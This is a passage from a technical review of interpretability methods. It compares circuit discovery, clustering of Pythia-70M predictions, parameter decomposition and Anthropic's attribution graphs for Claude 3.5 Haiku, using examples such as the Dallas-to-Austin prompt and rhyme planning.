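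Within a single task, the advantage was smaller. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, the method put 87 to 99% of the binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random grouping. However, the circuits from these groups clearly separated the two variants in only four of the seven pairs, and more weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups showed a separation in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the method didn't consistently find more structure than random grouping.

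In both models tested on binding, the program put questions about the first box in one group and most questions about the eighth in another, but mixed those about the middle boxes. It did this without being told that position mattered, although the prompts in this experiment differed mainly in position.

Researchers also chose the number of groups. For the mixtures of tasks, they used a statistical rule. Within tasks, the same rule produced too many groups, typically ten where there were two or three variants, so they set the number of groups equal to the number of variants, which they knew because they had written the variants. Someone with an unlabelled dataset couldn't do this. Rai and colleagues describe their groups as hypotheses and leave how to choose their number as an open problem.

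Steps 1 to 3 require choosing how to score edges, how many to keep and how far to compress the lists. The scores also require an output to measure and a counterfactual prompt. For binding, the counterfactual keeps the prompt's list unchanged and asks about a letter that isn't in it. Since the list comes before the question, its words have the same internal values in both prompts. So the scores can show how the model looks up a box, but not how it stored the pairs.

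After the program forms the groups, someone still has to work out what the questions in each group have in common. If a group contains questions about the first box, researchers can't tell from the grouping alone whether the model finds that box by its place, by its label or with a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could distinguish these possibilities because they had written them down first and designed prompts to separate them. Grouping can suggest where to divide a task, but researchers may then need a more detailed description of the steps to explain the division.

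### Different circuits with the same mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the opposite danger, that researchers will mistake differences between circuits for differences in what the model computes. Its main experiment uses a copying task. The prompt contains six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model should predict the sixth. The rule is the same whether the words are common or rare.

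The researchers divided words into four bands by their frequency in the text used to train the Pythia models, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They drew three samples per condition for each of five Pythia models and ran ACDC on each sample, which gave 75 circuits. They counted an edge as present only if the search selected it. When they instead kept every outgoing edge of each selected part, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, which would have hidden many differences.

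In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlaps were 0.385 and 0.366. Researchers who looked only at the edges might have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and then added those found in only one. If the edges specific to rare words belong to a special mechanism, for example, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, adding a condition's own edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of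 the five conditions did almost as well as the full circuits.

The researchers also swapped the model's internal values at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in values at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps inside one band. This is weaker evidence than the edge test, because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have its answer. A finished answer can work in the other prompt however the model arrived at it. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues' "cod" test addresses this problem for binding.)

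To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. In six models, removing attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing feedforward layers did the reverse. The same search produced circuits with an overlap of 0.21 between the two routes, compared with 0.79 between samples from one route. Adding one route's own edges gave no benefit on the other, where the figure was about −6%, compared with 81 to 97% earlier.

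*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports similar results for subject-verb agreement, where adding one band's own edges helped the other bands 94 to 99% as much. But that experiment again varied only how common the nouns were, so it doesn't show that all agreement sentences use one mechanism. Wu and colleagues' two groups of sentence frames could still be real.

### What would settle the question

The two sets of findings are compatible. There is no obvious reason why a change in word frequency would alter a model's procedure for copying, but a change in position might well alter how it finds a box. In Rai and colleagues' strongest cases, circuits transfer worse than those for different word frequencies in the copying study, but better than those for that study's two known routes. This comparison is only rough because the measures aren't identical.

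One-way transfer does little to distinguish the explanations. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A difference in size can't explain Rai and colleagues' 86 one-way cases, because they kept the same number of edges in every circuit. But the Pythia result shows that transfer can be lopsided even when other tests find no separate mechanism.

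A better test for binding would draw several samples for each position and find a circuit for each sample. Researchers could then add the edges specific to the eighth box to the edges that all positions share. If the added edges helped only with the eighth box, and did so for every sample, that would support a separate mechanism. If they helped about equally with all the boxes, the differences would look like by-products of the search. Researchers should also remove those edges from the otherwise intact model, because a circuit that works alone might not be the route the model normally uses, as the short path through head 10.7 illustrated.

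Even a perfect test of edges could miss differences in the signals they carry. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the answer for both name orders but receives different signals in each. The positional, lexical and reflexive signals for binding are also combined in the residual stream at the last word, and they may use many of the same edges. Searches that make one decision per edge for the whole prompt also can't show at which words an edge matters. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers would need to patch the signals themselves, using prompts designed like those about Ann and Tim.

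The model's mistakes could provide independent evidence of which mechanism it used. A model relying on imprecise information about position should often name an object from a neighbouring box, while one following a precise pointer to the wrong object could name an object from anywhere in the list. Researchers could check whether groups formed from edge scores also differ in these errors.

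## Pythia-70M: finding behaviours that nobody named in advance

Rai and colleagues' program could divide a task only after the researchers had chosen it. In their review, Sharkey and colleagues object to starting from tasks that people have defined, partly because networks often solve problems in ways that people wouldn't. Some image classifiers rely more on the texture of an elephant's skin than on its shape, and some identify a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. A small transformer learned modular addition (which wraps around, like the hours on a clock) by turning the numbers into waves, a method that researchers worked out only afterwards. Researchers have also deliberately chosen tasks that are easy to define and trace, which makes circuit discovery look easier than it is. Sharkey and colleagues call this problem "streetlight interpretability".

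An alternative is to have a program group a model's predictions on ordinary text by how the model seems to make them, and only then look for what each group has in common.

### Grouping predictions by the weights they depend on

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a language model's abilities consist of many separate skills, each of which it has either learned or not. If two predictions use the same skill, they should depend on the same weights. The researchers measured this with gradients. A prediction's gradient has one number for each weight, showing how much a small change to that weight would affect the model's error on that prediction. They tried the method on Pythia-70M, a small model with 19 million weights apart from those that encode its vocabulary:

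1. Collect 10,000 tokens from ordinary text that the model predicts correctly, with a probability above about 90%.
2. Compute the gradient for each prediction.
3. Compare every pair of gradients by the angle between them, where similarity = 1 − angle/180°.
4. Use a clustering program to group predictions with similar gradients.

Suppose a model had only four weights, and the gradients for three predictions were (3, 4, 0, 0), (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0). The first two are about 16° apart, so their similarity is 0.91. The third is at right angles to both, so its similarity to each is 0.5, and it would probably be in another group.

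With 400 clusters, many but not all of the clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a recognisable reason. One contained many different numbers, each the next in a numbered sequence. In a second model, trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of nouns that the story had already mentioned, and another of commas after phrases such as "One day" and "All of a sudden". Few researchers would have thought to write a dataset for those commas.

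Michaud and colleagues also tried the method on a network trained on 500 known subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of 1s. On average, predictions from the same subtask had more similar gradients than predictions from different subtasks. But the cluster sizes fell off less steeply than the true frequencies of the subtasks, so the clusters can't have matched the subtasks exactly.

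The method also assumes that each prediction in real text uses one skill, because it puts each prediction in only one group. Michaud's team calls this assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of increasing size, most predictions improved at several sizes instead of all at once, which suggests that several skills contribute to each one. Entity binding is a likely example, since three mechanisms act together on the same prompt.

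### A circuit of features for each cluster

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) sorted Pythia-70M's predictions into thousands of clusters. A cluster is only a list of predictions and doesn't show how the model makes them, so they then had a program trace a circuit for each cluster.

The parts of these circuits are features from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers trained on about two billion tokens of text without any labels. An autoencoder rewrites the model's internal activity at one place, x, as

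x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for most features on any given token. The term b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, between 1 and 15% of the variation in x. The researchers keep ε as part of the circuit so that a reader can see how much remains unexplained.

The metric m is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the text. A feature's score is the change in m when the feature is set to zero:

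score = m(feature set to zero) − m(normal run)

If removing a feature lowers the probability of "4" from 0.92 to 0.46, m rises from 0.08 to 0.78, so the feature's score is about 0.69. The program estimates these scores with averaged slopes, as EAP-IG does, then sums them over the words of each passage and averages the sums over the cluster. It keeps the features with the largest scores.

The researchers no longer have to choose an output, because it comes from the text, and they don't need a counterfactual prompt. The drawback is that the circuits can also include features for the general grammar that any continuation needs.

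Marks and colleagues first tested their features on ordinary subject-verb agreement, using counterfactual prompts. Fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison favours features somewhat, because each ε counts as a single part. The circuits for "The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like" shared over 85% of their features. In both, the model has to carry the subject's number past other words. These circuits had less in common with those for sentences where the subject is the last word. The same difference may well separate Wu and colleagues' two groups of sentence frames in GPT-2 small, and this result from another model makes that explanation more likely.

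### Two clusters that contained more than one mechanism

The cluster for numbered sequences includes texts like "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", where the next token is "4". Its circuit contains general succession features, which move many numbers and letters one step forward, and narrow induction features, each of which detects a repeated pattern around one particular number. Induction alone would copy the "3". In layer 5, the two kinds combine into a feature that turns "3" into "4" in lists of this form. Marks and colleagues count this as a union of distinct mechanisms, but since the two kinds of feature work together, it could also be one mechanism with two parts.

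A cluster of predictions of the word "to" is a clearer case. The word follows an adjective in "They were excited to" and the object of a verb in "They asked us to". Separate groups of features respond to these two constructions, and both groups raise the probability of "to" in the last layer without fully merging. The clustering program put the two constructions together, perhaps because predictions of the same word tend to have similar gradients. A circuit averaged over this cluster combines both groups of features, just as Rai and colleagues' mixed circuit combined addition and entity binding. Here nobody had mixed the tasks on purpose, and someone had to read the features one by one to notice the mixture.

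The evidence for both cases comes mostly from such reading, and Marks and colleagues say that evaluating the clusters and their circuits is an open problem. A more direct test would be to remove the features for objects like "us". The model should then stop predicting "to" after "They asked us" but still predict it after "They were excited".

### Human choices in the clustering

Researchers still made many decisions before the program grouped anything:

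| Decision | Michaud and colleagues | Marks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which predictions to include | 10,000 correct ones, with a probability above 90% | 8,192 or 100,000 correct ones, with a probability above 90% or 74% |
| Which to leave out | Tokens that complete a three-token sequence seen earlier in the text | Tokens that complete a two-token sequence seen earlier |
| What to compare | Gradients | Internal activity, estimated effects or gradients |
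| How many clusters | 400 for the published examples | The number that gives the most clusters with more than one passage |

The first row removes all the model's mistakes. The second removes most simple induction, one of the best-known behaviours of language models. Michaud and colleagues left it out partly because their program grouped such predictions poorly. Induction features still turned up in the number cluster, because "Chapter 4" has not appeared before and so passes the filter.

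The number of clusters affects what counts as one behaviour. With more clusters, "excited to" and "asked us to" might have fallen into separate clusters, and so might "3 to 4" and "4 to 5". Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear in advance which number to use. After the clustering, people also have to name the behaviour they see in each cluster. "Predicting 'to' as an infinitival object" is a grammatical description, and it fit both constructions so well that nobody could tell from it that they might be divided.

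Human judgement after tracing can be useful, though. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting either profession or gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession only 62%. The researchers traced the classifier's decisions, read the 67 features in the circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised the match with profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54%, close to chance. The researchers could see from the trace that the description "tell professors from nurses" was wrong about what the classifier did, because the features were readable, but they still needed the description to decide which features to remove.

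Pythia-70M was tiny even by the standards of 2023, and these results are now mainly of historical interest. Later researchers used clustering more narrowly, such as to divide a named task or sort a model's possible continuations of a single prompt. Others tried to divide the network itself instead of grouping its predictions.

### Splitting the weights

Autoencoder features describe a network's activity, but the weights do the computing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced parameter decomposition, which treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into a sum of components. A program adjusts the components to meet three objectives:

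- **Faithfulness:** The components add up to the original weights. (This is a different property from the faithfulness of a circuit.)
- **Minimality:** As few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** Each component involves as little machinery as possible, for example by staying within a few layers.

The first test was a network that compresses five input numbers into two and then tries to restore the original five. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per input. When only the third input is active, only the third column matters, so the natural decomposition has five components with one column each. Standard matrix decompositions can't find them, because they yield at most two components for a matrix with two rows. Parameter decomposition found all five. Their average match in direction with the real columns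 was 0.998, where 1 is perfect, but they were only 0.893 times as long.

This answer depends on the data as well as the weights. The inputs were usually active at different times. If the first two had always appeared together, the method probably would not have treated their columns as separate mechanisms.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by building components from smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, detects one pattern in the incoming activity and writes one pattern to the output. A small extra network estimates each piece's importance, g, for the current input, from 0 to 1. The program then multiplies the piece by

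mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. One with g = 0.6 keeps somewhere between 60% and 100% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can disappear altogether. Training rewards the program for keeping the output unchanged under these random cuts and penalises it for high values of g. On the five-input network, it had 20 pieces available and used five, with a match in direction of 1.000 and a length ratio of 0.993.

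The two methods disagreed about a harder case, a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues had split its output matrix into 100 components, roughly one per function. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the whole matrix acts as one component, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components could be active at once. Their own result also depends on a setting, since the output matrix again broke up into about one piece per function when they penalised importance too heavily. They could reject this result because the heavier penalty also made the network's output less accurate, but the choice will be harder in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows.

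*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a third variant, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which reconstructs the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights. Like Michaud and colleagues' clustering, it starts from these gradients, but it can assign several components to one example.

### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended parameter decomposition in 2026 to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about the size of Pythia-70M. Its method, VPD, tests random cuts and also searches for the most damaging ones. It penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, since such a piece may combine unrelated functions. Of the 38,912 pieces available, VPD used about 10,000, and on average only 205 mattered at any one token.

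Many of these pieces have recognisable roles, such as responding to forms of "to be" or to the first character of an emoticon. Most of those in the attention layers, including a pair that makes the model attend to recent words, are spread over several heads. A circuit with heads as its parts would split that pair's function across several nodes.

The number of pieces also depends less on the researcher's choices than the number of clusters did. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in regular use, counted in a slightly different way, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

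The decomposition still reproduces the model only roughly. When the researchers kept only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging cuts (160 steps instead of 20) also found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruined the output. The researchers say complete resistance to such searches wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they consider the question open.

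To trace a circuit with these pieces, the researchers still had to choose a behaviour, because even a simple prompt involves hundreds of pieces, most of them irrelevant to any one prediction. They chose the sentence "The princess lost her crown" and found that the model needs 150 pieces to predict "her" after "lost". When they required only that the chosen pieces be enough on their own, without testing other combinations, the number fell to six. Four of the six carry the information that a princess is female, and two detect the verb.

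The six pieces raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.895, which makes them an excellent circuit by the usual standard. But when the researchers searched for the worst way to leave the other pieces partly switched on, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce "her", but they can't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Under the same kind of search, the 150 pieces still gave "her" a probability of 0.443.

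A second prompt, "< u , v", gave similar evidence. Removing one group of attention pieces from the full model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from a circuit tested only for sufficiency made almost no difference. Much of the circuit research on named tasks uses tests closer to the weaker sufficiency test, and the researchers think this problem affects a large part of that work.

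### Assumptions about networks instead of tasks

The clusters and the weight components depend on claims about networks in general, though not on claims about any particular task. The VPD paper says it makes no strong presuppositions about what a mechanism is. But its penalties effectively define a mechanism as a simple piece of the weights that few inputs need and that can be removed on other inputs, in any combination with other unneeded pieces. A real computation that used most of the network on every input would fit this definition poorly.

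The choice of text also affects which mechanisms the program finds. A mechanism that responds only to a phrase missing from the text would never count as important, so nothing would lead the program to separate it from the rest. The text takes the place of a dataset, and although it is much broader, it can leave things out in the same way.

Unlike a task description, these general assumptions apply to every behaviour at once, so a failure on brackets counts against the same method that explained "her". They also make a researcher less likely to find a part only because they were looking for it. Jonas and Kording might have avoided their "Donkey Kong transistors" by first dividing the chip into parts that work together. A researcher who traces "her" through VPD's pieces has a similar safeguard, because the program divided the weights without any instruction to look for pronouns.

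## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing one prompt at a time

The VPD researchers had split a whole network into pieces, but they still had to pick a sentence before they could trace anything. A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had built a method that takes one prompt and one word of the model's response and graphs the internal steps that led to that word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make these graphs, called attribution graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

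The basic method doesn't require a dataset, a counterfactual prompt or a list of expected steps, so it is a good test of how little a task description can contain.

### A substitute for the feedforward layers

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor building blocks for an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the feedforward layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activity at one place, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation by predicting a layer's output from its input. Its units are features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feedforward layer and all later ones:

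a_k = JumpReLU(W_k × x_k)

ŷ_L = sum over layers k ≤ L of (V_kL × a_k)

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k is the activity of the features there, and ŷ_L approximates layer L's feedforward output. W and V are learned weights. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training penalises the gap between ŷ_L and the real output, as well as the amount of feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only 235 are active on a token.

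The imitation is far from perfect. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the researchers replaced all the feedforward layers with their best transcoder. The top prediction of this "replacement model" matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts, which the researchers had limited to ones the original got right without being very confident. Haiku's transcoder had nearly twice the reconstruction error of the smaller model's, 21.7% against 11.5%.

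To study one prompt, the researchers add the replacement model's exact error at each place back in as an "error node" and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

### Edges, pruning and groups

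Holding attention fixed also makes the direct effects between features linear. The strength of an edge is the activity of the source feature multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Here is an invented example for a feature that stands for Texas:

| Source | Activity | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
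| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |
| **Total input** | | | **3.0** |

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It first converts each edge into a share of its target's input, ignoring signs. "Dallas" supplies 2.0 / 3.0 = 67% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half of the input to the output "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" through "Texas" is 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33. If "Dallas" also supplies 10% of the input to "Austin" directly, its total influence is 0.43. The program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 1/10 of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges.

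The researchers next label the surviving features by hand, looking at the texts that activate them, and merge features with similar roles into groups. In a prompt for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital", each most strongly in a different context or capitalisation. For this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D, so the researchers treat the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for all the cases they wanted to explain.

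The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by suppressing or boosting a group of features in Claude itself and checking whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes the tests more convincing. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the version with the largest effect. In a broader check, a graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, but predictions got much worse many layers downstream.

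### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could do the same, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found both in the graph. On the longer path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. These combine with features that favour naming a capital, and together they raise the score of "Austin". There are also direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", which skip Texas. The researchers then intervened on the groups:

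| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens but "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens but "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model outputs something that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model outputs "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, but they had to inject those features more strongly.

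These results are good evidence for the two-step path, but they don't show how much of the answer comes from the shortcut. They also don't test whether an attribution graph can reveal unexpected steps, since almost anyone would have guessed "Dallas, Texas, Austin" beforehand. Someone with that guess could have tested it with ordinary patching, by swapping values between the Dallas and Oakland prompts.

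### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A rhyming poem provided a better test. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because language models produce text one token at a time, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing most of the second line without planning its last word. Features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would combine only at the last word to favour "rabbit".

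The researchers traced back from "rabbit" and found important features on the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features contributed to the final word. They also contributed to the earlier word "like", through features that are active before comparisons, and so influenced how the line reached its ending.

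"Planning" implies that these features control the line rather than just being active early, so the researchers tested whether they do. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with wording that led towards "habit". They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. Then they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In one of these poems, it followed a line ending in "fall" with "And all the world is wet and green", which ends with the injected word but doesn't rhyme.

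Needing a hypothesis can mean needing to choose what to explain or needing a guess about the steps behind it. Here the researchers needed only the first, and they chose the word "rabbit" at the end of this couplet. They also had a guess about the steps, which was wrong, but the trace didn't depend on it. They found the correct hypothesis by reading the graph and then tested it with interventions.

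Testing only the expected steps might have left the mistake undetected. If a researcher had assumed that the model combines rhyme and meaning at the last word, and had looked only at that position, the experiment could have seemed to confirm improvisation, because features that favour "rabbit" are active there. Attribution graphs avoid this particular error by tracing influence back to whichever position it comes from.

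The evidence for planning has limits. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacks the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. They also didn't formally record their predictions beforehand, so we have only their recollection of what they expected.

### From one prompt to other inputs

A graph explains one response, but researchers can use its features to find other inputs that activate the same features. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another works out the last digit using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

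They then looked for ordinary text that activates this feature. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 should end about 39 minutes later, and in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of volume 36. If volume 1 appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995.

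Nobody writing a dataset for addition would think to include journal citations. The feature's activations revealed these inputs, which is some of the best evidence so far that examining a network can help determine which inputs belong to a task.

Features can be too narrow to cover a whole task. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders produced even narrower features. Researchers who grouped inputs by shared features could therefore split "saying 'during'" into many tasks or few, depending on the size of the transcoder.

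### What the researchers still choose

Someone has to choose a prompt and an output word before tracing can start. The choice of output affects what the explanation includes, as the choice of metric does in circuit discovery. A graph for "Austin" includes features that favour naming any capital. Those features would mostly drop out of an explanation of why the model preferred "Austin" to "Sacramento", because they favour both words.

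The pruning level is another choice, and Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. For one acronym prompt they compared four settings. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
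| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can also make mechanisms look more different than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and studied 27 features that seemed independent of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The groups and their labels depend on human judgement, and the labels can be wrong even for arithmetic. Working only from example texts, the researchers at first thought the feature for "6 plus 9" was for any sum ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could test the feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Features about rabbits or refusals can't be tested on every possible input.

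Researchers then simplify the graph again by removing features they find boring, such as those that only detect a maths problem. The model needs these features, but they don't explain which number it outputs. A counterfactual prompt would cancel them automatically, but researchers remove them by hand and so decide which part of the behaviour needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output the simplified diagrams account for.

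### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published findings cover only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method works, the main mechanism can be visible within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, though checking it takes longer.

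Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there, which is the interesting part. A graph for the Mary-and-John sentences would presumably have the same gap. It might show "Mary" being copied to the output, but it wouldn't explain the attention behind the copying, which Wang and colleagues spent most of their trace explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of pairs of interacting features.

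Tracing fails in a different way on unfamiliar text. When the researchers traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also show only active features. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a name suppresses them. To explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to know why these features are inactive, but they first have to find them among tens of millions of other inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They acknowledge that adding inactive features to a graph requires a hypothesis about which ones matter, and that this detracts from what they call "hypothesis-free analysis". The second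 prompt works like a counterfactual prompt, so this method, too, sometimes needs a contrast that a person has thought of.

### Single prompts without a replacement model

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, trace single prompts in the original model instead. They argue that replacement models take a lot of compute to train and may not compute answers the way the original model does. Their circuits consist of edges between attention heads and feedforward layers, and they score each edge with EAP-IG.

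Scoring edges on one prompt is noisy. On the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges found from a single sentence recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on that sentence. A circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% over the dataset. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, so a method that uses only one prompt has to deal with it in another way.

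The usual faithfulness score caused trouble too. On one multiple-choice question, the model gave the right option 0.04 less probability than the average wrong option. On the altered question the figure was −0.16, and for a circuit of 5,000 edges it was +0.10. The usual score is (0.10 + 0.16) / (−0.04 + 0.16), or about 2.2, although the circuit favours the right answer and the model doesn't. Wu and Barez replaced it with

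score = 1 − |model − circuit| / |model − altered|

and set any negative result to zero. The circuit is off by 0.14, which is more than the 0.12 that separates the two questions, so it scores 0.

The researchers write up to nine paraphrases of a prompt, find a circuit for the original and each paraphrase, test every circuit on the original prompt and keep the best. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, circuits found this way scored about 0.6 on general-knowledge benchmark questions with only 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges to do as well. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten circuits raises the score by itself, but this can't explain the whole improvement, because in one subject area the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits were ten times as large.

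The paraphrases bring back part of the task description. For multiple-choice questions, a language model rewrote the question. For the Mary-and-John task, Wu and Barez used nine other sentences from the dataset as paraphrases, with different names, places and objects. They could do this only because someone had already decided that all these sentences pose the same problem.

For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez created the altered prompt by keeping the options and replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The resulting circuits show how the model connects the question to the options. An earlier benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, and Wu and Barez point out that circuits found this way mostly show how the model matches labels.

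Circuits for single Mary-and-John sentences overlapped with the circuit for the whole task by about 0.3 on average, and 30 to 50% of their edges also appeared in the task circuit. For one sentence, Wu and Barez compared the task circuit with circuits from the original wording and five paraphrases, each with 500 edges. All seven circuits shared 66 edges, which Wu and Barez take as preliminary evidence of a common core. Some of the other edges may reflect real differences between sentences, but 23 appeared in every circuit except the one from the original wording, which looks more like noise.

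There is some evidence that the better-scoring circuits are also more useful. The researchers used the circuits to find gender-related features, then removed those features on 32 sentence openings, such as "The doctor said that", where GPT-2 small strongly prefers one gender. Removing features from the best circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst.

### The Dallas prompt in another model

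Franco and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B with ACC++, their method for explaining why each head attends where it does. Gemma also answers "Austin". In their trace, head 16.3 connects "capital" with the final word, "is". Feedforward layer 17 then adds a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 look for geographical associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence, where two feedforward layers and another head strengthen it.

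This account identifies the components that carry out the computation, which Anthropic's graph doesn't. But it goes from "Dallas" to "Austin" without describing a separate Texas step. Gemma may rely more on a direct association than Haiku does. The Texas step could also take place inside a feedforward layer, where an ACC++ trace stops. Anthropic's original graphs, by contrast, follow the feedforward computation but take attention as given. Because the comparison uses only one prompt, and both the model and the method differ, it can't show which explanation is right.

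Running both methods on one model would be a fairer comparison. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that makes attribution graphs for models with downloadable weights. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have since re-implemented the method.

### Explaining one answer among many

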